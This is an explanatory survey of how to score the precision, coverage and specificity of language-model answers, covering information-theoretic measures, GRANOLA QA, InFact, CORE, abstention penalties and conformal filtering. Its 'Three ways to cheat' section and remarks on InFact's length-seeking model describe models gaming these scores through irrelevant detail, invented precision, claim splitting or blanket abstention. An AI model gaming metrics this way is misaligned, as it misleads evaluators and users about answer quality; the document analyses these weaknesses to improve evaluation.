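When Santillana asked for open-ended summaries of whole races, the usual failure was instead to include claims that couldn't be confirmed from the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a long narrative and had a precision of only 0.49, with a recall of 0.42. Measuring only recall would have missed the unconfirmed claims.

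#### Weather forecasts

Santillana repeated the test on five of the six models (all except claude-sonnet-4-6), using 150 US government weather records per language. The key facts were the temperature, wind, chance of rain and sky conditions. grok-4.3 had the highest precision in all three languages (0.945 in English, 0.941 in Spanish and 0.975 in Portuguese), but never the highest F1, because it covered only about half of the key facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision and the highest F1 in English and Spanish, but in Portuguese it had the lowest score on both.

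In English, the most precise model's F1 was 0.20 below the best in the weather data, compared with 0.05 in the racing data. The gap was also larger for weather in Spanish, and smaller only in Portuguese. These figures don't clearly support Santillana's view that the effect is milder for weather because a weather record has fewer facts to leave out.

#### Asking for everything

The models may have left facts out because nobody had asked for them. The standard prompt contained an instruction to explain the decision from the data, but none about length. Santillana therefore gave five models an English prompt with an instruction to state every fact the data supported and a list of the kinds of fact to include.

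| Model | Recall, standard prompt | Recall, "cover everything" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Santillana concludes that the prompt didn't cause the low coverage. Precision rose for four of the models and stayed at 0.88 for grok-4.3, although Santillana writes that the extra length reduced the models' precision somewhat.

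It seems unlikely that asking a model to state all the key facts would make it state only a third as many. A scoring fault could produce the same pattern. Santillana warns that when the claim extractor exceeds its usage limit, failed extractions can silently count as zero coverage, and that this reversed a ranking in the study until a second scoring run corrected it. If extraction had failed on two thirds of grok-4.3's answers, the model's measured recall would have dropped from 0.84 to about 0.28, while its precision might not have changed. The published figures don't show that this happened, but they don't rule it out, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of prompting until someone repeats it.

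The same doubt applies, though less strongly, to Portuguese, where grok-4.3's recall also fell without a drop in precision. The model may have written less, which would be easy to check from the length of its answers.

#### How well the scores have been validated

No human has checked the extracted claims or the scores. Santillana compared the metric with a separate judge model, gpt-5.5, on 120 explanations and found a correlation of 0.55. When a language model from a different company extracted the claims, the systems ranked in the same order as with the original extractor. The ranking from a simple pattern-matching program agreed less well, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in English.

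The precision scores also differ between the paper's main results and its comparison of extractors. In the main results, gemini-2.5-pro has an English precision of 0.82, below both gpt-5.5 and grok-4.3. In the comparison of extractors, it scores 0.90, above both. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is far larger than the 0.001 difference behind the Portuguese example.

The untuned models' omissions weren't inevitable. Santillana trained several small models on explanations that a program wrote from fixed templates, and they reached an F1 of about 0.98 on new decisions. But those templates state the key facts by design, so the result mostly shows that a small model can learn to fill them in. In another method, which needs no training, a model receives a list of its wrong claims and missing facts and revises its explanation. This raised gpt-5.4-mini's precision from 0.64 to 0.88,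 as measured by the pattern-matching program, but Santillana gives no corresponding figure for recall.

The list of facts is complete only for the kinds of fact that the program looks for. One model was asked to explain how a driver had held off a rival for two laps, using data that mentioned a protected teammate but didn't name him. The model named Verstappen and added that the move had affected the championship. Neither detail was in the data, but the extractor ignored both because it had no category for such claims, and the explanation got a perfect precision score. Such a list also can't measure how well an answer explains why a strategy worked, which may be what a racing fan most wants to know.

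## Measuring how specific a claim is

Strict recall gives "Recovery was faster" no credit, while lenient recall gives it the same credit as "The drug cut median recovery from 9 days to 7". Neither score is quite right, because a patient learns something from "faster", but much less than from the figures. A specificity measure quantifies this difference.

### Content and information

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, proposed two measures. Both start from the idea that a sentence informs people by ruling out possibilities. If p is the probability that a claim is true, judged before anyone reads the source, then

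content = 1 − p

information = −log₂ p

Information is measured in bits, and a claim gains one bit each time it halves the remaining possibilities. Suppose recovery takes a whole number of days from 1 to 16, each equally likely.

| Claim | Days left open | p | Content | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Recovery took 7 days" | 1 | 1/16 | 0.94 | 4 bits |
| "Recovery took 7 or 8 days" | 2 | 2/16 | 0.88 | 3 bits |
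| "Recovery took at most 13 days" | 13 | 13/16 | 0.19 | 0.3 bits |
| "Recovery took between 1 and 16 days" | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

The drug-trial claims compare two recovery times, one with the drug and one without. If each could be any of the 16 lengths, there are 256 equally likely pairs. "From 9 days to 7" matches only one pair, so it carries 8 bits of information. "Two days faster" matches 14 pairs and carries 4.2 bits, while "faster" matches 120 and carries 1.1. On these assumptions, the generic "faster" carries about a seventh as much information as "from 9 days to 7".

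Only the measure in bits adds up across independent claims. Three independent yes-or-no facts, each with a probability of one half, carry one bit each and three bits together. Measured by content, the first adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. Carnap and Bar-Hillel found this implausible, so they introduced the measure in bits. Bits are therefore the better choice for an answer with several claims. On either measure, a claim adds nothing if it follows from earlier claims in the answer, as "recovery took less than two weeks" follows from "recovery took 7 days".

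Neither measure depends on whether the claim is true. "From 9 days to 5" also carries 8 bits, although the source contradicts it. A self-contradictory sentence gets the highest possible score because it rules out everything. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, calling such a sentence "too informative to be true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives a more practical example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false but more informative than "there will be between 100 and 200 people", which is true.

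The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose theory the encyclopedia also describes, counts only true statements as information. A simpler remedy for scoring an answer is to check each claim against the source and count bits only for the claims that pass.

### Where the probability comes from

Giving every possibility the same weight is easy but rarely realistic. Carnap and Bar-Hillel worked with small artificial languages that had a limited number of individuals and yes-or-no properties, and no measured quantities such as length. Their running example, a census that records the sex and age group of three people, has 64 possible results. English has no fixed list of possibilities, so "Recovery took 7 days" carries 4 bits if we allow 16 possible lengths and 5 bits if we allow 32. Equal weights also prevent learning from experience, since finding that two residents in the census are young would not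 make it more likely that the third is.

Readers also start with different knowledge. A doctor who already knows that recovery takes 6, 7, 8 or 9 days, and considers each equally likely, gets 2 bits from the exact figure and none from "at most 13 days".

The choice of p can reverse the order of two claims unless one entails the other, because the weaker claim is then always at least as probable. With equal weights, "7 days" carries 4 bits and "between 14 and 16 days" carries 2.4. But if earlier trials suggest a 50% chance of 7 days and only a 3% chance of 14 to 16, the exact figure carries 1 bit and the range carries 5, because bits measure surprise and the range is more surprising despite being vaguer.

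A language model can estimate p directly or by answering the same question many times. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, had Llama 3 8B answer each question 100 times and grouped the answers with the same meaning. They started with the most common answer, added similar ones in steps, and had GPT-4o write a vaguer claim to cover each larger set. They used these sets to control how vague an answer should be, but the share of sampled answers a claim covers could also serve as p. A claim that covers 20 of the 100 answers would carry 2.3 bits, and one that covers 80 would carry 0.3.

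This estimate reflects how likely the model is to give an answer, which may not match what the reader knows. If the model gives the same answer 100 times, that answer carries no information by this measure, even for a reader who has never heard it.

### Answers ranked by level of detail

A ranked list of correct answers avoids the need for probabilities. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, introduced GRANOLA QA, a test in which each question has several correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, they are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A response is accurate if it matches any of them. Its informativeness depends on i, the most specific level it matches:

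informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

The developer chooses λ, which controls how quickly credit falls. If λ is 0.5, the first three levels earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37. If λ is near zero, all correct answers earn almost the same credit, as in lenient recall, and if it is very large, only the most specific one earns credit.

Yona and colleagues took 12,452 questions from an existing dataset and looked up short descriptions of the people and places in Wikidata, a public database. The language model PaLM 2-L then wrote the less specific answers, for an average of 2.9 answers per question. They checked 124 questions by hand and found no incorrect answers, but 6% of the examples included a trivial answer, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer, and 9% had an answer in the wrong position.

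When PaLM 2-L answered the questions in the usual way, 49.5% of its responses matched the original answer and another 5.6% matched only a less specific one. The gain from accepting less specific answers was much larger when a model adjusted its level of detail to its uncertainty. An ordinary similarity score could not have replaced the ranked list, because BLEURT, a model that rates how close two texts are in meaning, scored correct but less specific responses (0.28 on average) almost the same as wrong ones (0.26).

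The main weakness is that the levels are unevenly spaced. Friedrich Hayek and "an economist" are one level apart, as are Rhodes University and the city of Makhanda, but "an economist" leaves thousands of possible people while Makhanda leaves only a few possible places to study. Yona and colleagues also note that less specific answers are easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian, without knowing anything else about them.

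### InFact's reward for detail

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) turns ranked answers into a training reward. A correct answer at level j earns 1/√j, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. Credit falls slowly, so a correct answer at the fourth level earns 0.5, compared with 0.22 under the GRANOLA formula with λ at 0.5.

One odd consequence is that a vaguer answer requires more confidence. An answer at the first level beats abstaining if it is more than 50% likely to be right, but one at the vaguer ninth level has to be more than 75% likely.

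The training set contained 1,000 questions from GRANOLA QA and 2,000 that ask for a list, such as the awards a person has received. For list questions, the complete list is the top level, and each missing item moves the answer down a level. The reward therefore combines specificity with coverage. Omitting one award lowers the reward as much as naming the city where someone was born instead of the hospital.

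The researchers trained the model in two stages. In the first, the model answered each question. If its answer was correct but not at the most specific level, they trained it on an answer one level more specific, and if it was wrong, they trained it to say that it didn't know. In the second stage, they trained it to prefer answers with higher rewards.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the informativeness score on GRANOLA QA rose from 53.4 to 64.2. Training the same model only on the most specific answers raised it to 58.0. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 28.9% to 61.7%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 28.9% to 21.5%, so the trained model attempted only about 35% of the questions. Cohen and colleagues describe the losses in recall as minor, but on this dataset the number of correct answers fell by about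 a quarter.

The researchers also examined 200 of the trained model's mistakes. In 13% of them, the answer was much longer than the original model's, and the researchers suspect that the trained model had learned to treat length as informativeness. The evidence for this explanation is weak because they did not report the same comparison for correct answers.

### Weighting claims by surprise

CORE, the filter for trivial and repeated claims, decides which claims to keep by estimating how informative each one is. Jiang and colleagues use an inference model to estimate the probability of each claim given each statement on their list of generic ones. The claim's weight is −log p, where p is the highest of these probabilities.

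Among the sets of claims without repetition, CORE then selects the one with the greatest total weight. It keeps a compound claim whole or in parts, depending on which version has more weight. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a text that says a coin lands both heads and tails. Ordinary precision would be 50%, since one of the two parts must be true, but CORE keeps the impossible compound claim and gives the text a score of 0.

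The weights affect only this selection. The final score is still the share of selected claims that the evidence supports, with each claim counted equally. "Recovery was faster" won't be on a list of generic statements about trials unless someone adds it, so it could pass the filter and score 1.0, the same as the sentence with the figures. CORE is therefore good at removing claims with almost no content, but it doesn't reward an answer for any further specificity.

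### Scores based on words

Other tools estimate specificity from the words in a sentence, without a list of answers or a source. The best known is SpeciTeller, which Li and Nenkova released in 2015 and trained mainly on news. It uses features such as sentence length and word rarity. *Learning Probabilistic Sentence Representations from Paraphrases* (2020) found that SpeciTeller worked well on news but worse elsewhere. *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (Ko, Durrett and Li, 2018) introduced a predictor that adapts to unlabeled text from a new domain. The paper reported 50% to 68% less error than a leading system trained on news when both were tested in three other domains.

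*Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias, 2026) compares SpeciTeller with a later version of Ko's predictor on about 1.3 million sentences from Wikipedia and three sets of software documentation. The two tools often ranked sentences differently by specificity, with a rank correlation of 0.51 on Wikipedia but −0.07 on the documentation for Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The later version of Ko's predictor also did worse than the published results on the original test domains, so some of the difference between the tools may come from changes to the code.

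SpeciTeller's scores were strongly influenced by sentence length, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between the two on Wikipedia. Its average score was 0.75 for Wikipedia and 0.29 for the Python reference manual, although a programming manual needs to be very exact. Adjusting for length reduced this gap by less than a third. Repeating a "such as" clause in one sentence and adding the string "02d 23h 58m 59s" raised the sentence's score from 0.277 to 0.595.

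A longer sentence can be less specific than a shorter one. One of the vague rewrites in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* replaces a man's exact date of birth with the statement that he was not born on "a typical or common birthdate". The rewrite has nearly twice as many words as the original but rules out almost nothing.

Language models can replace these older predictors, but their ratings depend on the instructions. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) prompts a model to rate specificity from 0 to 1 by how many names, places, organizations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations a text contains. This list covers the durations in "from 9 days to 7" but nothing in "twelve patients stopped because of nausea." Changing "twelve patients" to "5% of patients" would add a listed item but no information for a reader who knows that the trial enrolled 240 people.

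### Counting the questions a text can answer

Another approach is to write a set of questions and count how many a reader can answer from the text. It extends the question-based checks that compare a summary with its source. A reader told that "the drug cut recovery from 9 days to 7" can answer whether the drug helped, by how much, and how long recovery took with and without it, while a reader told that "the drug made recovery faster" can answer only the first question.

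In the 16-day example, this count is the content measure multiplied by 16. The questions are "Did recovery take more than 1 day?", "more than 2 days?" and so on up to 15. The claim "7 days" answers all 15, "7 or 8 days" answers 14, and "at most 13 days" answers three. Each claim also rules out that same number of days, so dividing the count by 16 gives the content value in the table above.

Bits correspond instead to asking yes-or-no questions one at a time, choosing each after hearing the previous answer. Four such questions can identify one day out of 16, because each can halve the remaining days.

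Real questions don't form such a neat series, and the count depends on who writes them. Questions written from the answer will favor whatever the answer mentions. A fixed list avoids this, but whoever writes it has to judge what matters, as with a rubric. A question such as "How long did recovery take?" also needs a rule for whether "about a week" answers it.

### Agreement with human judgment

People often disagree about how specific a sentence is, which limits how well any measure can match their ratings. D'Antonio and colleagues had three people without specialist knowledge rate 80 sentences from two sets of software documentation on a five-point scale. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), ranged from about 0.20 to 0.30 for Ansible and from 0.07 to 0.49 for GitHub. SpeciTeller's rank correlation with the pooled ratings was 0.48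 for Ansible and 0.72 for GitHub. This suggests that it captures some of what people mean by specificity, at least for these sentences, which the researchers chose partly because SpeciTeller scored them very high or very low.

Comparing two texts can be easier than rating one. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), GPT-4o and human annotators judged from the text alone which of two answers was more informative. They agreed on 91 of 100 pairs from one benchmark and 94 of 100 from another.

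*PROMPT2BOX* (2026) reported much weaker results. Four annotators judged which question in each of 50 pairs was more specific, or whether the two were equally specific. They agreed with one another 45.3% of the time on average, against 33% by chance, and GPT-5.1-mini agreed with their combined labels 56.3% of the time. But the annotators split evenly between "more specific" and "less specific" on only one pair. On another 13 pairs, two called the questions equal and two saw a difference. People seem to disagree mostly about whether a small difference counts, so a measure may be reliable only for large differences in detail.

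A useful measure of specificity should also help someone choose between revisions of a sentence. D'Antonio and colleagues had a language model write three revisions of each of 60 sentences, with instructions to make the sentence more specific, less specific or equally specific. Choosing the revision by its SpeciTeller score gave the requested result 83.3% of the time, compared with 71.7% for always taking the first revision. With revisions from a second, larger model, the gain was only 5 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance. One of the researchers rated all the revisions in each set.

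### Three ways to cheat

A model might raise its specificity score by adding irrelevant detail, inventing exact figures, or splitting one claim into many. The table shows how each of these methods affects each measure.

| Measure | Irrelevant detail | False precision | Splitting claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits, counted for the whole answer | Raises the score | Raises the score | No effect |
| GRANOLA QA | No gain | Usually scores 0 | Not applicable to a single short answer |
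| InFact | Might encourage longer answers | Scores −1 if wrong | Not applicable to a single short answer |
| CORE | Can raise the score unless the relevance filter is on | Fails if the evidence doesn't support it | Repeats don't count, but overlapping claims can |
| Word-based scores | Often raises the score | Often raises the score | Varies with the tool |
| Number of questions answered | No gain with a fixed list | Raises the score unless someone checks the answers | No gain with a fixed list |

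Irrelevant detail can outweigh the answer. If a trial could have any number of participants up to 1,024, all equally likely, "The trial enrolled 240 adults" carries 10 bits, more than the 8 bits in the result the user asked about. CORE has an optional relevance check that gives no weight to claims from irrelevant sentences. The check judges whole sentences, so an irrelevant clause in a relevant sentence could still be given weight.

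False precision is a problem for any measure that looks only at the claim. SpeciTeller can't check whether "from 9 days to 5" is true. GRANOLA QA compares a response with correct answers, but only by word overlap. If a man was born on December 1, 1958, the response "August 15, 1958" has an overlap score of 0.5 with the less specific answer "1958". With a threshold below 0.5, the wrong date would get credit for the right year.

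Splitting an answer into overlapping claims inflates its score if the scorer adds up the claims separately. "Recovery took between 5 and 8 days" and "recovery took between 6 and 9 days" carry 2 bits each, so adding them gives 4 bits, the same as naming the exact day. Together they leave three possible days and carry only 2.4 bits. CORE would keep both claims because neither entails the other, and a model could use many such claims to reduce the effect of an error on its score. Scoring all the claims together avoids this because the total depends only on which possibilities remain.

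All three tricks lose most of their value if a scorer first removes unsupported claims and then measures how much the rest say about the key facts:

information recall = bits conveyed about the key facts ÷ bits in the key facts

For the change in recovery time, the specific sentence scores 8 ÷ 8, or 1, and "faster" scores 1.1 ÷ 8, or 0.14. The enrollment figure scores 0, and so does "from 9 days to 5" if the scorer treats it as one claim. The scorer still needs a list of key facts and has to choose p. For example, allowing recovery times of up to 32 days instead of 16 would lower the score for "faster" from 0.14 to 0.10.

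## When a less specific answer is the right one

Counting the bits of information an answer gives about the key facts favors the most detailed answer that the source supports. But when the exact figure isn't available, the honest answer is a range. This can happen when one retrieved passage reports a recovery of 7 days and another 8, or when a model is unsure which row of a table applies.

Giving a single figure in such a case misleads readers, because they take detail as a sign of accuracy. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) gave people an estimate of when a project would be finished and asked for the earliest and latest dates they considered possible. People gave a narrower window when the estimate used finer units, even when the estimates were equivalent.

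### What people want from an estimate

A range can also be too wide to be useful. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates of unknown quantities by preference. One quantity was the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. Only the wide range contains 159, but 90% of participants preferred the narrow one.

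To explain such choices, the two researchers proposed that people add up a score for accuracy and a score for informativeness. Informativeness depends on the width of the range. The measure of accuracy, which Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe in more detail, divides the error by the precision that the speaker claimed:

normalized error = (true value − midpoint) ÷ width

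The midpoints of the two ranges, 145 and 175, miss the true value by similar amounts, 14 and 16. Dividing each error by the width of its range gives a normalized error of 1.4 for the narrow range and 0.06 for the wide one. The wide range is far more accurate by this measure, so the participants must have put a lot of weight on narrowness. The narrow range is 25 times narrower, which is equivalent to halving the width between four and five times. Preferring it makes sense if each halving makes up for an increase of more than about 0.3 in normalized error.

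The participants had nothing to lose from a wrong estimate, though. Someone who had to print a flag for every member country might well have chosen differently.

People who produce estimates also tend to choose ranges that are too narrow to reliably contain the right answer. In the 1997 paper, three groups of 43 or 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group chose from ranges of preset widths, as if answering a friend. The second gave ranges they were 95% sure were right, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. The groups' ranges contained the right answer 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. Asking for 95% certainty didn't produce significantly wider ranges, and the typical person in that group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time.

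Psychologists usually call this overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster suggest instead that people use the width of a range to signal roughly how far off they might be. The correlation between width and error, which averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 in the three groups, supports this. Listeners also notice at once when an estimate is vague but may learn only much later that it was wrong, so speakers have a reason to favor detail. Both explanations could be partly right. Either way, a reader who takes such a range as a firm limit will often be wrong.

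The problem is worst when people know little, because no range is both narrow enough to be useful and wide enough to be safe. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that such people often gave a more precise answer than their own confidence justified. Offering "don't know" as an option let them avoid doing this.

### A decision rule

Suppose a model has to say how long recovery took, and the possible answers are again the whole numbers from 1 to 16. It gives a 50% chance to 7 days and an 80% chance to 7 or 8 days, and it is certain that recovery took at most 13 days. If a correct claim earns its bits and a wrong one earns nothing, then

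expected information = chance of being right × bits

| Claim | Chance of being right | Bits | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 days" | 50% | 4 | 2.0 bits |
| "7 or 8 days" | 80% | 3 | 2.4 bits |
| "At most 13 days" | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 bits |

The middle option, a two-day range, scores best. Narrowing a claim is worthwhile when its information in bits grows by a larger factor than its chance of being right shrinks. Going from two days to one raises the bits by a third but cuts the chance of being right from 80% to 50%. The exact day would score better if its chance of being right were above 60%.

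The result depends on how accurately the model estimates its chance of being right. If the two-day answer were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth 1.8 bits and the exact day would be the better choice. The rule also treats all wrong answers alike, so a guess of 7 days earns nothing whether the truth is 8 days or 16. If near misses are useful to the reader, the exact answer is worth more than the table shows.

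Errors usually do harm as well as earning nothing. If each error costs a fixed number of bits, the rule becomes

expected score = chance of being right × bits − chance of being wrong × cost

| Answer | No cost | Cost of 5 bits | Cost of 15 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 days" | 2.0 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| "7 or 8 days" | 2.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| "At most 13 days" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

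If the penalty for an error is 5 bits, giving the exact day is already worse than giving no answer. Once the penalty exceeds about 10.5 bits, "at most 13 days" becomes the best answer. A relative planning a visit can probably tolerate an error of one day, while a surgeon scheduling a second operation may need the safe upper limit.

A model can also combine a hedged specific claim with a firm, less specific one. "Probably 7 days, and certainly no more than 13" gives the reader more information than either half alone, provided the hedge is faithful and the scorer doesn't remove it.

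The philosopher Isaac Levi had described the same trade in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Someone who accepts a claim risks error in exchange for relief from doubt, and people can reasonably differ in how much risk that relief is worth. Levi expressed this attitude as a number for boldness, q, between 0 and 1. In a simple case with equally weighted possibilities, the value of accepting a claim is

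value = chance of being right − q × share of possibilities left open

For a very bold person (q = 1), the three claims about recovery score 0.44, 0.68 and 0.19, so the two-day answer again scores highest. When boldness is below about 0.29, "at most 13 days" scores highest. Unlike the preferences in the United Nations study, Levi's account never ranks a false answer above a true one, however vague the true one is.

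Rewarding people only for giving ranges that contain the truth as often as promised encourages useless ranges. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* gives the example of someone who earns a reward if 90% of ten ranges contain the truth. The best strategy is to give nine ranges of "between 0 and ∞" and one absurd range that is sure to miss. Statisticians have a better rule, the interval score, which penalizes each range for its width and, if the range misses, adds a penalty that grows with its distance from the truth.

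### How point schemes price an abstention

Most tests of question answering use cruder scores. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, a model should always guess. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by penalizing wrong answers, because a made-up answer can damage users' trust more than a missing one. It has 4,409 questions for systems that answer from web pages and databases. Human graders give 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The automatic version merges the first two grades into a single score of 1.

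If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score under the automatic version is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The expected score is therefore positive only when the model is more than 50% confident. An answer that can receive at most 0.5 from a human grader needs more than a two-thirds chance of being acceptable for its expected score to be positive.

In general, a penalty of k points makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of k ÷ (1 + k). Working backwards, a test designer who wants models to answer only above a confidence of t should set

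penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

That gives a penalty of 1 for 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests the same three targets but prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, which would set the threshold at 67%. It mainly proposes stating the target in the test's instructions. A model can then follow one policy for every target, answering whenever its confidence is above the stated figure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty, by contrast, gives a model only one threshold.

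Models don't necessarily have the right confidence threshold for answering by default. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B abstained only when its confidence was below about 39%. Under CRAG's automatic scoring, it would lose points on average by answering when its confidence was between 39% and 50%.

Even a small penalty can change which model looks best. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

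| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is two points ahead on accuracy alone. A penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer reverses the order. With a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so a model that never answered would score higher than either.

This weakness also affects AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, which models answer from memory. A grading model labels each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

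100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that no real model came close to always abstaining. The one that answered least often still attempted 42% of the questions.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easier to misread:

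hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

Of the questions a model didn't get right, this is the share it answered wrongly. A model that never answers has a perfect rate of 0%. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong has a rate of 100%, while one that gets 5 right and abstains on the other 95 has a rate of 0%. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests only 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), is third at 8%. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with 1%. Such small models probably know far less than the leading models, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

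AA-Omniscience gives no credit for a less specific answer. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. The answer "25" counts as partially correct, which earns 0 points, the same as abstaining. A model with high confidence in 25 but not in the decimal therefore can't score higher by giving the rounded figure than by abstaining, and it loses a point if that figure is wrong. Rounding does keep the hallucination rate down, because a partially correct answer doesn't count as an error.

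A separate selector can decide when to abstain on the answering model's behalf. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) tests one that decides whether to show a fixed model's answer. On the trivia test TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than a calibrated confidence cut-off did, with fewer errors among them. The paper presents this as progress in selecting answers and doesn't claim that the models abstain reliably on other datasets.

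### Removing uncertain claims

A long answer usually contains both high-confidence and low-confidence claims, so abstaining altogether discards the high-confidence ones too. Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality method removes only the low-confidence claims.

1. People check every claim in a set of sample answers, called the calibration set.
2. A model scores its confidence in each claim. In the best-performing version, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number of these that contain the claim.
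3. For each sample answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes every wrong claim.
4. The developer sorts these cut-offs and picks one high enough for the target. With 50 sample answers and a target of 80%, it is the 41st from the bottom.
5. The system removes every claim in a new answer that scores below this cut-off and merges the rest into a paragraph.

If the new question comes from the same population as the samples, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to fall at any of the 51 places in the sorted list. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st is therefore at least 41 in 51, or just over 80%. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, although the system then has to remove more.

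On biographies, meeting the 80% target meant removing about half of the claims. For example, the filtered answer about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy kept his career at *The Globe and Mail* but dropped his date and place of birth and three nominations for a literary prize.

The guarantee is an average over many questions and many possible calibration sets, so the 80% may not hold for obscure people or any other particular group. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly drew calibration sets of about 25 answers, the share of fully correct answers typically varied by about 9 percentage points. They also counted subjective claims as correct, so a filtered answer could keep opinions that no source would support.

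Rehman and Yeh's experiment showed that an empty answer satisfies the guarantee. In their results for Llama 3.1 8B on the HotpotQA question set, the effect grows with the target. The last column, which treats empty responses as fully supported, can be calculated from the second and fourth.

| Target | Responses with any content | Claims kept | Fully supported, among responses with content | Fully supported, among all responses |
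|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 67% | 77% | 81% |
| 90% | 61% | 41% | 85% | 91% |
| 95% | 21% | 11% | 89% | 98% |

The method met all three targets, but only because of the empty responses. With a target of 95%, the source fully supported 89% of the answers that weren't empty. When the target rose from 90% to 95%, the source supported a smaller share of the claims that Rehman and Yeh kept, 87% instead of 91%, so the claims with the highest scores apparently weren't the most reliable.

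The guarantee can also fail if the new answers differ from the calibration set. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the method on claims by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target in several tests, most sharply on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the target level but left many more answers empty.

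Chen and colleagues suggest reporting the share of answers that still have content after filtering, along with the accuracy of those answers alone. They also suggest checking whether the filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. They found that a small entailment classifier ranked claims at least as well as the language models they tried, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

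### Making uncertain claims vaguer

Deleting Valpy's date of birth also removes the year and the decade, which the model might have known. Conformal linguistic calibration keeps part of such a claim by making it less specific. GPT-4o writes increasingly vague claims to cover more and more of the 100 answers sampled from a model. If most answers to "When did Brexit happen?" are 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019, because a claim about neighboring years is easier to write. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the claims go from "Kyiv" to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" and then to such a center anywhere in Ukraine.

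The remaining step is to decide how many of the 100 answers a claim must cover. Jiang and colleagues try different values on calibration questions and accept only those that a statistical test shows have a low enough error rate. With a high probability that the developer chooses, the resulting setting has an error rate on similar questions below the chosen limit. This guarantee is stronger than one that holds only on average over calibration sets, because it limits the risk of drawing an unlucky set.

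The guarantee covers only correctness as rated by a judge model, and the researchers changed the judge's instructions so it wouldn't mark answers down for being general. The guarantee doesn't limit how vague the claims can get. GPT-4o's rewrites also aren't guaranteed to become steadily weaker, which is one reason to test each setting separately.

Sampling 100 answers per question takes a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to rewrite claims itself, using 3,770 examples. It learned to adjust its claims to the requested confidence. For example, it left the founding date of the United States alone but shortened a less famous person's date of birth to the year. The statistical guarantee doesn't apply to this model, and it also produced the nearly empty claim about "a typical or common birthdate". Still, it followed the requested confidence levels better than the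 untrained model did. When prompted to be less specific, the untrained model often replaced names with "someone" or "something".

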